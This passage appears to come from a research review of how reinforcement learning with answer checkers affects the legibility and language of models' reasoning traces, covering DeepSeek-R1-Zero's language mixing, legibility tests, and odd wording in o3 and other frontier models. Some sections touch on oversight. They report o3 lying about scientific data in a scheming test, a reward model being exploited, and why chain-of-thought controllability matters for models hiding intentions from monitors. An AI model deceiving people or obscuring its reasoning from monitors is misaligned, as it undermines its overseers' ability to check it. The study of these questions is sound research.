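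To find out why reinforcement learning stays closer, they compared four methods on the chemistry questions. Two learned from the model's own responses and two from responses written in advance. In each pair, one method also learned from wrong answers. Both methods that used the model's own responses reached a given accuracy with a much smaller KL divergence. Learning from wrong answers made little difference.

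They also prove that, in an idealised setting, this kind of training converges to the policy closest to the starting model among all those that always succeed. If the policy can represent any distribution, that closest policy is the filtered model that a vanishing KL penalty would produce. The theorem requires a convex family of policies, which neural networks don't form, and real training can give a different result. The filtered model would keep every format that sometimes works, but the small models in *Echo Chamber* converged on one format and almost abandoned the others.

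*RL's Razor* appears to contradict Sullivan and Koller, who found more drift after RLVR than after SFT in two of their three models. However, the two studies measure distance from different reference points, and SFT on human-written solutions can move a model away from its starting point and towards human writing at the same time. The two models that drifted more after RLVR also began with almost no ability at the task, so they had few successful responses to learn from.

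This restraint can't explain a difference between checkers and preference models, because RLHF also trains on the policy's own responses. But it makes a competent model less likely to drift quickly into unreadable text when trained with a checker alone.

### How far a long run can go

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) asked whether RLVR takes a model beyond what it could already do. For each question, they sampled up to thousands of responses from a model before and after RLVR and recorded whether each version ever succeeded. Their main test case was ProRL, a method for unusually long RLVR training that combines a KL penalty with periodic replacement of the reference model. Four of them are also among ProRL's developers.

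The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved. Both models solved another 2,388, and neither solved 793. Most of the improvement came from more reliably solving questions that the starting model could already solve. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL succeeded on the first attempt 96 per cent of the time and its starting model 12 per cent, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. Every model in the study lost the ability to solve more questions than it gained, though the larger models lost and gained few.

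Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same dataset with SFT and, separately, with DAPO. SFT preserved or widened the set of solved questions on all six benchmarks, while DAPO narrowed it on four. This result is compatible with *RL's Razor*, because KL(π₀ ‖ π) gives little weight to rare successes. If a solution that the starting model writes one time in a thousand becomes a hundred times rarer, the divergence rises by less than 0.005 nats.

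A model can be limited in which questions it can solve without being limited in how it writes. Wu and colleagues also measured the ProRL model's perplexity on reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. On competition problems that neither ProRL nor its starting model could solve, perplexity on Claude's traces rose from 8.76 for the starting model to 14.91 for ProRL, an increase of about 0.53 nats per token. It also rose on problems that only the starting model could solve, but fell on those that only ProRL could solve. The ProRL model had moved away from other models' ways of reasoning except where it could solve new problems. These traces are not human writing, so the figures are only indirect evidence of language drift.

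*ProRL* argues that the starting model tightly limits what reinforcement learning can add only on tasks where that model already had plenty of training, and that long runs on less familiar tasks can extend its abilities substantially. Wu and colleagues' results partly support this, since 39 of the 48 newly solved questions were outside mathematics. Other projects report larger gains. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications for programs. Within 256 attempts, the trained model solved 33 problems that its starting model could not, and lost only one. *KARL* (2026) trained agents to search for information, and after three rounds they did better in two attempts than the starting model did in sixteen.

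Some apparent discoveries by trained models disappear when the starting models are sampled more. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) rechecked 121 problems that only the trained models had seemed able to solve, and the starting models solved 87 of them when given 56 more attempts. Long training can also make a policy rigid. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) tested a ProRL model on nine problems it always got wrong, giving it the opening of a correct solution written by its starting model. With the first 128 tokens of that solution, none of its 288 continuations reached the right answer. With 4,096 tokens, 17 per cent did, and most of the rest returned to the model's usual mistake.

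Long runs on unfamiliar tasks can therefore move a policy far from its starting point, as Sullivan and Koller's account of drift would predict. None of these studies tested whether people could still read the traces.

### Where training starts

A policy that starts from a base model has no fine-tuned habits of clear explanation to preserve. *ProFit* (2026) compared reinforcement learning from a base model with runs that began after SFT. When training started from the base model, KL divergence climbed to about 0.17, and the entropy of the policy's next-token choices fell and then rose above 6, comparable to choosing evenly among 400 tokens. The paper suggests that the outputs were degenerating into noise. KL divergence stayed below 0.05 in the runs that began after SFT. All the runs used the same reward checker, so it can't account for the difference.

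DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a base model, but RLVR now often follows other training. DeepSeek's recent pipeline, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), puts SFT first. *Olmo 3* (2025) adds a stage of preference training between SFT and RLVR. In one comparison, adding this stage raised the average benchmark score after 1,000 steps of RLVR from 71.9 to 74.1. Each preference pair combined a strong model's response with a much weaker model's, so even this stage did not use people's choices directly.

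The table below lists the usual differences between the two kinds of training. Step counts are only a rough guide to run length, because a step in *Scaling Up RL* uses 256 prompts with 16 responses each, while a step in *PAIR* uses one prompt with four responses.

| Restraint | RLHF | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Usually present, to keep the reward model accurate | Often absent, as in *QwenGyre*, or weak, as in *Euston*; sometimes loosened further by replacing the reference model |
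| Run length | 500 to 1,000 steps with early stopping in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments | 1,000 steps in the *Olmo 3* comparison; 3,000 for the ProRL model that *BroRL* (2025) trained further |
| Starting model | Usually an SFT model | A base model for DeepSeek-R1-Zero; an SFT or preference-trained model in many later recipes |
| Text scored | The whole response in early systems, which wrote no separate trace | The final answer, sometimes with a check on format; the trace itself usually goes unscored |
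| Source of training responses | The policy's own samples | The policy's own samples |

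## Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training had almost none of the usual restraints on drift from human-like text. DeepSeek trained it directly from a base model for thousands of steps, using a checker for rewards and a KL penalty whose reference model was updated along with the policy. Its mixed-language traces are the best-known example of odd writing after RLVR. DeepSeek later limited this mixing with a rule that only counts words, which suggests that an anchor to human-like text does not have to come from human preferences.

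### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek deliberately skipped SFT. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* argues that human-written solutions often leave out reflection and checking, so a model that imitates them may never find better ways to reason.

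DeepSeek used GRPO with two rule-based rewards. The accuracy reward for mathematics was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise; code was checked against test cases instead. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains that the format reward encouraged the model to write out and label its reasoning before giving the solution. Neither reward depended on the language of the reasoning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek avoided learned reward models to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting a scorer's flaws.

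The loss also included a KL penalty. For each sampled response, DeepSeek added β times

ρ − ln ρ − 1, where ρ = π_ref / π

Here ρ is the reference model's probability of writing the response divided by the policy's. The expression's average over the policy's samples equals KL(π ‖ π_ref). If the policy is fifty times as likely as the reference model to write a response, then ρ = 0.02 and the response contributes 0.02 + 3.91 − 1 = 2.93. Whenever DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy, ρ returned to 1 for every response and the penalty returned to zero, no matter how much the policy was mixing languages by then.

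DeepSeek published detailed settings for a smaller version of the experiment, using a Qwen 2.5 base model with 32 billion parameters. That run lasted more than 10,000 steps with a penalty coefficient of β = 0.001. The reference model was replaced every 400 steps, which divided the run into about 25 rounds. In theory, 25 rounds at 0.001 let the model move as far from its starting point as one round at 0.00004. If R1-Zero's settings were similar, its penalty did almost nothing to prevent a habit from building up slowly.

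### How much R1-Zero mixed languages

DeepSeek lists "endless repetition, poor readability, and language mixing" among R1-Zero's problems on the model card for its successor, DeepSeek-R1, but gives no frequencies. In the supplement, DeepSeek tentatively attributes the mixing to the base model having learned mostly from Chinese and English text. The questions in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data were also all in Chinese or English. This would explain why those two languages appeared together, but it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning made mixing more common than it was in the base model.

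Some of the other changes in R1-Zero's output were recognisably human. During training, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was nearly absent at first and surged after step 8,000. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, found little or no incoherence when it tested R1-Zero on ARC-AGI-1.

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) measured the mixing independently. The study gave ten models the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, in both Chinese and English, and counted switches between the two languages, ignoring formulas. Only DeepSeek-V3-Base switched on more than 0.6 per cent of the English problems. The table shows the results for eight of the models on the Chinese problems, with the paper's figures for tokens between switches converted to a switching rate.

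| Model | Training | Problems with a switch | Switches per 1,000 tokens | Tokens outside the prompt's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Base model | 14.8% | 1.5 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT and RLHF | 8.8% | 0.5 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes RLVR | 77.4% | 4.6 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Includes RLVR | 29.2% | 1.7 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Base model | 32.2% | 5.2 | 2.53% |
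| DeepSeek-V3 | SFT and RLHF | 8.4% | 0.3 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR only | 10.9% | 0.1 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT, RLVR and preference rewards | 27.1% | 1.5 | 0.38% |

Li and colleagues conclude that SFT and RLHF suppress mixing and that RLVR brings it back. The Qwen models fit this pattern well. They say mixing rates are low after RLHF because RLHF gives higher rewards to text in a single language, which is the second claim in the anchor hypothesis applied to mixing. But they did not test any reward model, and their comparison cannot separate the effects of RLHF from those of SFT. They call their conclusion about RLVR preliminary because most RLVR models also go through other stages of training.

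R1-Zero is the only model in the table that went straight from base model to RLVR, and it doesn't fit the pattern well. It switched languages on 10.9 per cent of the Chinese problems, compared with 8.4 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. That difference is within sampling error for 500 problems, and R1-Zero switched less often per token. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, switched on three times as many problems as R1-Zero, but Li and colleagues disregard that figure because the base model tended to ramble without stopping.

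The sampling method may have hidden some of R1-Zero's mixing. Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of switching language at each token, greedy decoding will never produce a switch, while random sampling will produce at least one in about 78 per cent of 1,500-token traces. DeepSeek sampled at random when it collected traces from R1-Zero, and it warns in its supplement that greedy decoding makes long-reasoning models repeat themselves more. The low figure for R1-Zero is therefore weak evidence that it seldom mixed languages in ordinary use. It does show that training a base model with a checker alone does not necessarily make switching the model's most likely choice.

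### A reward for staying in one language

To reduce the mixing in R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes it as the proportion of words in the trace that belong to the target language:

r_lang = (words in the target language) / (all words in the trace)

DeepSeek tested this reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already fine-tuned on DeepSeek's reasoning examples, comparing about 5,000 steps of reinforcement learning with and without it. Language consistency gradually declined without the reward and stayed stable with it. The decline was modest. DeepSeek's chart of consistency covers only the range from about 0.86 to 1, so the great majority of words stayed in the target language throughout. Accuracy on competition mathematics was comparable, but performance on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench was slightly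 worse with the reward.

This is the closest DeepSeek came to a controlled experiment on drift, because the two runs differed only in the language reward. Starting from SFT did not stop the model from mixing languages, but a fixed rule about words did. The rule does not measure what people prefer and cannot distinguish a clear sentence from gibberish in the same language. People's preferences played a part only when DeepSeek's developers decided to accept a small loss of performance for consistent text. The supplement reports the experiment for one small model and mentions no repeated runs, so the size of the coding loss is uncertain.

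Suppose the developers add r_lang at full weight to an accuracy reward of 0 or 1. As with the penalty in the earlier group of eight, GRPO then discourages mixing when mixed traces lose more reward from r_lang than they gain from higher accuracy. A trace that is half English on a Chinese problem loses 0.5, which few gains in accuracy could offset, and this suggests why such a simple reward works. A trace with 2 per cent of its words in English loses 0.02, so light mixing could still spread if it raised accuracy by more than two percentage points.

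On problems that the policy always solves, even slight language mixing affects the update. If all eight responses are correct and four of them contain 2 per cent English words, the rewards are 2.00 and 1.98. The standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The checker alone would have produced no update. The language reward should therefore penalize mixing more heavily on easy problems than on hard ones, where accuracy varies within the group.

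R1's results in Li and colleagues' test are consistent with this. R1 switched languages on 27.1 per cent of the Chinese problems, but 99.6 per cent of its tokens were in the language of the prompt. A model can apparently earn nearly all of the consistency reward while using an occasional foreign word.

### When the checker favours another language

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Collapse*, studied a more drastic change of language. They translated the GSM8K arithmetic problems into Chinese, Korean and Ukrainian, then used GRPO to train three small instruction-tuned models on them: Llama (3 billion parameters), Qwen (1.5 billion) and HyperCLOVA-X (1.5 billion), which is specialised in Korean. They recorded the models' accuracy and the share of their words that were in the question's language.

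| Model and language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words in the target language before | Words in the target language after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Chinese | 62.0% | 69.4% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| Llama, Korean | 46.8% | 61.3% | 90.5% | 82.4% |
| Llama, Ukrainian | 53.8% | 70.9% | 97.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen, Chinese | 62.1% | 63.4% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| Qwen, Korean | 38.7% | 42.2% | 98.5% | 96.1% |
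| Qwen, Ukrainian | 34.8% | 39.7% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| HyperCLOVA-X, Korean | 60.7% | 63.2% | 98.6% | 98.2% |

Llama switched from Ukrainian to English between about steps 100 and 250, and its accuracy rose sharply over the same period. Before training, it solved 80.2 per cent of the problems in English and 53.8 per cent in Ukrainian. If English traces also led to correct answers more often on Ukrainian questions, the checker would have reinforced them more often, as it did the mixed responses in the group of eight.

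Qwen kept writing in Ukrainian even though its accuracy gap was larger than Llama's, at 73.8 per cent in English against 34.8 per cent in Ukrainian. An accuracy gap alone was therefore not enough to make a model switch to English. Reinforcement learning can only make a behaviour more common if the policy already produces it occasionally, and Llama may have switched to English more often than Qwen. On the harder MATH500 problems, only 78.4 per cent of Llama's words were Ukrainian before training, compared with 92.6 per cent of Qwen's. Park and colleagues did not test this explanation.

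Harder training problems could cause the same collapse in a stable model. After 1,000 steps on Korean GSM8K, 88 per cent of Qwen's words on MATH500 were Korean. When Park and colleagues added more difficult problems to the training set, the share was 69 per cent after 1,000 steps and 2.1 per cent after 2,000. Accuracy on MATH500 reached 46.7 per cent in the 2,000-step run, compared with 25.7 per cent after 1,000 steps on GSM8K alone.

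Park and colleagues also tried DeepSeek's language-consistency reward. It almost completely prevented Llama's switch from Ukrainian to English but lowered accuracy by roughly 5 to 10 percentage points. DeepSeek's model lost much less accuracy, perhaps because it did not have to reason in a language it knew poorly.

They describe the collapse as largely irreversible, but the evidence for this is weak. They took a Qwen model that had learned from R1's outputs, trained it on Korean problems, and found that its use of Korean fell steeply. They mention no reward for writing Korean in this run. Based on their earlier results, we would expect a further fall without one, so the run does little to show whether a reward for Korean could have brought the language back.

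Li and colleagues found more direct signs of selection in a series of checkpoints from Tina, a small openly available reasoning model. Mixing increased during reinforcement learning, and mixed-language responses consistently did better than single-language ones within the groups that GRPO compares, so GRPO made them more probable. This can happen without the policy producing strange text. Llama's English traces were presumably as readable as its Ukrainian ones to someone who knows English. But if people almost always answer Ukrainian questions in Ukrainian and a policy does so only 0.3 per cent of the time, this change alone amounts to about 5.8 nats of drift on Sullivan and Koller's measure.

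### Whether mixing improves reasoning

If mixing languages makes reasoning more accurate, any anchor that prevents it will reduce accuracy. Sullivan and Koller link such losses to their theorem about drift, but the experiments suggest a more ordinary explanation, that models reason better in some languages than in others.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of language mixing by blocking English tokens while QwQ-32B-Preview worked on Chinese problems. This lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 5.6 percentage points, a statistically significant drop, but raised it on fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese university entrance exam. They suggest that the model answers these exam questions better in Chinese but still switches to English out of a habit that helps on other problems.

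Many of the observed switches resemble those of bilingual people. The model used "undefined" in the middle of a Chinese sentence about division by zero, where the Chinese equivalents are more ambiguous and take two tokens instead of one. It also used English names for theorems, and sometimes changed language completely when it got stuck, though it often still failed to solve the problem. Blocking tokens is a crude way to measure the benefit of such switches because it forces the model to continue with a word it would not otherwise have produced, which may itself do damage.

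As an alternative to an outright ban, Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the model's internal activity whether a language switch would help. Blocking the switches it predicted would hurt and forcing those it predicted would help raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on MATH500 and 2.9 on the entrance examination questions, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 across five random splits of the data. The gains are small and uncertain, but they suggest that the timing of the model's switches is far from ideal.

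Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) covered more languages in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, using logic puzzles in six languages at seven levels of difficulty and multiple-choice questions in 15 languages and 18 subjects. For each model, they measured the share of lines in its traces written in each language and calculated the entropy of these shares, which is zero if every line is in the same language. A trace written entirely in the wrong language also has zero entropy, so this measure would miss the collapse that Park and colleagues found.

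Mixing was most common when the question was in neither English nor Chinese, and it generally increased with difficulty. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's outputs, the entropy was 0.11 on elementary mathematics, 0.32 at high-school level and 0.39 at college level. Final answers mostly stayed in the language of the question, which Wang and colleagues attribute to training that focuses on the final answer and does not constrain the reasoning steps.

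They then restricted the traces of three R1-derived models to particular scripts. Forcing the models to reason in the Latin alphabet on Hindi puzzles raised accuracy by 44 to 115 per cent of its original value. Accuracy on Arabic and Japanese puzzles also rose when the models had to reason in Latin or Chinese characters. On English, French and Chinese puzzles, restricting the models to the question's own script left accuracy about the same, while forcing them into the other script lowered it. Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters was no better than allowing only one of them.

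The last result suggests that the benefit comes from access to a language the model handles well, and that mixing is how the model gets that access. This would also explain why Li and colleagues found that English helped on MATH500 but not on examination questions that the model knew better in Chinese. Wang and colleagues also read off the most likely word at each layer of the models. For Hindi questions, these words were mostly in the Latin script until near the last layers of the 70-billion-parameter model. The share of each script inside the models correlated with its share in the traces, with coefficients between 0.72 and 0.996. However, each correlation is based on only seven difficulty levels, and any two quantities that change steadily with difficulty would be strongly correlated.

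More recently, *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (2026) created mixed-language training tasks for specialised subjects with little training material outside English. With the same amount of supervision, RLVR on these tasks improved performance in the target language more than training on English tasks, target-language tasks or a combination of the two. English performance was about the same. The mixed tasks seem to help models connect a question in one language with knowledge acquired in another, but this does not require them to mix languages in their reasoning.

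### From R1-Zero to R1

R1's traces are easier to read than R1-Zero's. R1's training included preference models, but DeepSeek introduced them last, after several other measures against language mixing, so they may not explain the improvement.

| Stage of R1's training | Method | Measures affecting the language of traces |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start | SFT on thousands of rewritten R1-Zero traces | Filters against mixing and repetition, translation into the question's language, human rewriting and checking |
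| First reinforcement learning stage | Rule-based rewards | Language-consistency reward |
| Second SFT stage | About 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others | Removal of traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks |
| Second reinforcement learning stage | Rule-based rewards and preference models | Indirect effect of the helpfulness score; harmlessness score for the whole response |

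For the cold start, human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more traces in the same style, and people checked the results. This stage changed the model's use of pronouns as well as its choice of language. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek says that R1's vivid style mainly reflects the company's design choices, and warns that it may lead users to trust the model too much.

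The second SFT stage shows the limits of the language-consistency reward, which counts target-language words. DeepSeek collected its reasoning examples from a model already trained with this reward, and still found the output "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read". It had to filter out mixed-language traces again, as well as long paragraphs, which the reward can't detect.

When DeepSeek later added preference models, the helpfulness model scored only the final summary, so it could have affected the language of the trace only through the weights that produce both. DeepSeek's published instructions for judging which of two answers is better list correctness, helpfulness, relevance, concision and, where appropriate, creativity, but not keeping to one language. The harmlessness model scored the whole response, including the trace, but only for risky or biased content.

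DeepSeek also found that the helpfulness reward model was unsafe to optimise for long. Over about 700 steps in one run, the reward rose while the policy's success rate on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek attributes this to biases and inaccuracies in the reward model. Length may also have contributed, since DeepSeek trained the reward model on sequences of at most 8,192 tokens and then used it with no length limit, but DeepSeek does not test this in the supplement.

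By contrast, the language-consistency reward kept its target stable for about 5,000 steps. The comparison favours the simpler reward, because a word count directly measures one narrow property, while a helpfulness score is a proxy for many. The Codeforces result concerns coding ability, so we can't infer from it whether the policy's writing became less human. It does show that adding a preference model can cause new drift, along with whatever restraint it provides.

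These changes did not make R1 worse at reasoning overall. The success rate on hard LiveCodeBench problems was 17.1 per cent for R1-Zero, 23.2, 30.4 and 33.2 per cent for R1's three intermediate checkpoints, and 34.4 per cent for the finished R1. On a mathematics benchmark, R1-Zero scored 77.9 per cent and R1 79.8 per cent, according to Nature Asia. The rest of the training more than offset any loss in performance from the language-consistency reward.

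The changes did not eliminate mixing either. Nature Asia notes that R1 still mixes languages occasionally and that DeepSeek optimised it only for Chinese and English. In Wang and colleagues' puzzles, R1's entropy was 0.02 for English questions and 0.48 for French ones. The smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs also mixed languages, although they were trained only with SFT. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model's average entropy was 0.23, compared with 0.07 for the model it was based on, and most of the increase came from Arabic and French questions. DeepSeek had removed mixed-language traces from the training examples, but most of the examples were in Chinese and English. Fine-tuning on such data can evidently shift a model away from other languages even without reinforcement learning.

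The case supports the third claim in the anchor hypothesis well, since language consistency declined under an answer checker and stopped declining once the reward covered the language of the trace. But it gives almost no evidence that a preference model would have prevented the decline. R1-Zero and R1 differ in their SFT data, filters, language reward and preference rewards, and DeepSeek isolated the effect of only the language reward. Repeating DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter experiment with a third run, in which a preference model rather than a word count scored the trace, would test the preference model's effect much more directly.

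## Unreadable reasoning in other models and its possible causes

If training with checkers makes reasoning unreadable, models that have had a lot of it should write strange traces, regardless of who built them. In practice, some of these models write much stranger traces than others, and researchers disagree about how common strange traces are and what causes them. One much-discussed piece of evidence turned out to depend on which company was running the model.

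### A legibility test with a faulty host

In 2025 Arun Jose gave R1 the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, without the answer options. R1 answered each question three times, and GPT-4o scored the traces, giving higher scores to less legible text. The traces averaged about 4.3, and some were complete gibberish.

Jose had accessed R1 through a service that routes requests to hosting companies, and one host, Targon, had answered every request. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated the test with Jose's code on a different host, Novita.

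| Measure | Targon (original) | Novita (re-run) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The accuracy figures indicate that Novita, not Targon, was running R1 properly. The rise in correct answers with Novita could be chance, but the fall in wrong answers is about three standard errors if we treat the responses as independent. On the questions where Targon's traces averaged 7 or more for illegibility, R1 was wrong 78 per cent of the time with Targon and 48 per cent with Novita. Selecting the questions with Targon's worst traces exaggerates that gap somewhat, but its direction fits a fault in Targon's setup that damaged both the traces and the answers. We don't know what the fault was.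 Both hosts apparently stored the model's weights at the same reduced precision, and there is no official version to compare because DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service.

Jose found the re-run convincing and conceded that the original paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. Jose wrote that comparing accuracy across hosts first would have been the right check, and that the grader had also marked down some traces that were legible but hard to follow. Jose still thinks some other results are interesting. Across 100 samples for each of 100 questions, legibility correlated very little with correctness overall, but on many individual questions the more legible traces did clearly better or clearly worse. Strange text could also help a model reach an answer even if clearer text would have helped more.

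The same study gave R1-Zero a score of 4.59, barely above R1's. If a hosting fault inflated R1's score, it may have inflated R1-Zero's too, so the test is weak evidence about how readable R1-Zero was.

### Traces that a weaker model can follow

Accuracy offers a way to measure legibility without asking a judge for an opinion. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether a weak model could finish a problem from part of a stronger model's trace. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. Two small models, with 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters, received the first x per cent of a trace and continued from there. If μ(x) is their accuracy, the trace's transfer utility is the average

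U = (1/50) Σ μ(x), for x = 2, 4, …, 100

A trace scores well if it gives a weak reader enough to finish the problem early on, and badly if it skips steps the reader can't fill in or leaves everything useful to the end. Roytburg and colleagues used only problems that all 12 models had solved, to keep the comparison fair.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for brevity | Rank for transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|
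| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 68% | 6 | 10 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

R1 came third. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI and the most accurate of the 12, came second to last. Longer traces generally transferred better (a correlation of 0.68), as one would expect if short traces leave out steps. Length doesn't fully explain the ranking, since the ranking after adjusting for length still correlated at 0.73 with the original.

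The ranking does not follow the type of reward. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which had only SFT on R1's outputs, ranked seven places below R1. Training against a checker is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a low score.

The differences matter for oversight, at least in mathematics. When weak models judged whether a trace's answer was right, they did much better with R1's natural mistakes than with GPT-OSS-120B's. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of errors they caught with the share of flagged errors that were real, were 0.85 for R1 and 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B. On the science questions, transfer utility did not predict how well the weak models judged answers once Roytburg and colleagues controlled for length, probably because the models lacked the facts needed to check them.

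They also scored the traces with two open preference models. On problems that every model had solved, preference score had almost no correlation with transfer utility (−0.08 and −0.09 across models and datasets). A third reward model, trained to grade individual steps of mathematics, did no better. Optimising traces against a preference model would therefore not automatically favour reasoning that others can follow. The result doesn't show whether preference models would give low scores to real gibberish, because all the traces compared had led to correct answers. A small language model may also struggle with things that a person finds easy, and vice versa.

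### Control over the trace

Researchers have also tested whether models can change how they reason when told to. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced more than 13,000 tasks that each pair a problem with an instruction about the reasoning trace, such as to avoid a keyword or write only in lower case. Controllability, the share of traces that comply, ranged from 0.1 to 15.4 per cent across the frontier models OpenAI tested. It was somewhat higher in larger models but fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on mathematics.

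A trace can be readable and still ignore instructions, so that last result doesn't measure drift. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.2 was not supposed to write "XOR" in its reasoning. It noted in plain English that the word had already appeared, then used it several more times. A model with good control could also write unreadable text on request. OpenAI treats low control as good news, because a model that can't reshape its reasoning will struggle to hide a bad intention from someone monitoring it.

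The Olmo result is still relevant to the claim that a checker does not constrain the reasoning trace. A reward for correct mathematics does not favour traces that follow style instructions, so training can erode that habit whenever something else earns more reward. OpenAI says it does not yet know why control is low, and it did not compare the Olmo run with one that used a preference model.

Low controllability scores may also partly reflect how the request is worded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that a prompt tuned by the UK AI Security Institute raised Mythos 5's controllability considerably. With prompts of this kind, the institute found that Mythos 5 obeyed constraints on its trace 64 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Yet Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning as denser and harder to interpret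 than its predecessors'.

### Odd wording in frontier models

The most famous strange traces come from OpenAI's o3. In *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, Andresen discusses one that includes the phrase "synergy customizing illusions", from a test in which o3 went on to lie about scientific data. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI published the trace in September 2025.

Such phrases are common in o3's reasoning. In the online discussion of *The Unintelligibility is Ours*, an essay on strange traces, one participant suspected that the published examples were about one in a thousand cases. Others pointed to published statistics showing that the word "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in o3's traces as in web text, and that the odd words were more frequent on ordinary science questions than in tests for scheming. The first participant then accepted that the phrases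 were very common.

Later OpenAI models share some of this vocabulary. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, published excerpts from the traces of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that contain o3's "marinade" and "illusions". This wording matters in practice because METR based its risk assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on an analysis of its traces. Apollo Research found that 0.55 per cent of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016 per cent of GPT-5's. Many of these words made sense in the surrounding English sentences, but they were more frequent when the model was stuck in a loop.

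These models are probably not independent cases. Some participants in the discussion think OpenAI trained GPT-5 and its successors partly on o3's traces, or built them on the same base model. Either would pass on a style without any new drift, which would make the series closer to one observation than to four.

Anthropic reports a more extreme example from the training of Mythos 5. In a few reinforcement learning environments, long traces filled with invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis. In the worst case, a card puzzle, most long attempts near the end of training began in understandable language and gradually turned into incomprehensible strings of card symbols, arrows and skull emojis joined by hyphens. The model usually returned to normal prose shortly before it called a tool or replied to a person.

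Most of Mythos 5's reasoning is much less strange. Anthropic describes it as dense, jargon-filled or telegraphic, and says it is only rarely almost illegible. On mathematics and physics problems with known solutions, a judge model found the relevant method stated in Mythos 5's traces about as often as in those of other recent Claude models.

Participants in the discussion who had read reasoning traces from many other developers' models, including DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemini, Grok and Kimi, found them far closer to ordinary English than o3's. These impressions are informal, but they cover models that are more capable than o3 and have probably had more reinforcement learning. One participant found even R1-Zero, which had few restraints, considerably easier to read than o3.

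### Rival explanations

Several causes could produce unreadable reasoning, and they lead us to expect different things.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | Case that fits it best |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure on the trace | Style wanders, differently in each run, while any text covered by the reward stays normal | Mythos 5 returning to normal prose before a reply |
| Pressure for short traces | Missing words and dense symbols, which get worse as the penalty on length increases | GPT-OSS-120B's brief traces, which weak models struggle to use |
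| Novel tasks | The strangest text on tasks that the starting model could seldom solve | Llama and Gemma on GSM8K |
| Leftover habits without a function | Removing the odd words does no harm, and later models can inherit them | o3 repeating "disclaim disclaim" |
| Useful private shorthand | Removing or replacing the odd words lowers accuracy, and each term has a steady meaning for the model | Mythos 5's card notation |
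| Serving faults | Strangeness depends on the host and comes with lower accuracy | R1 on Targon |

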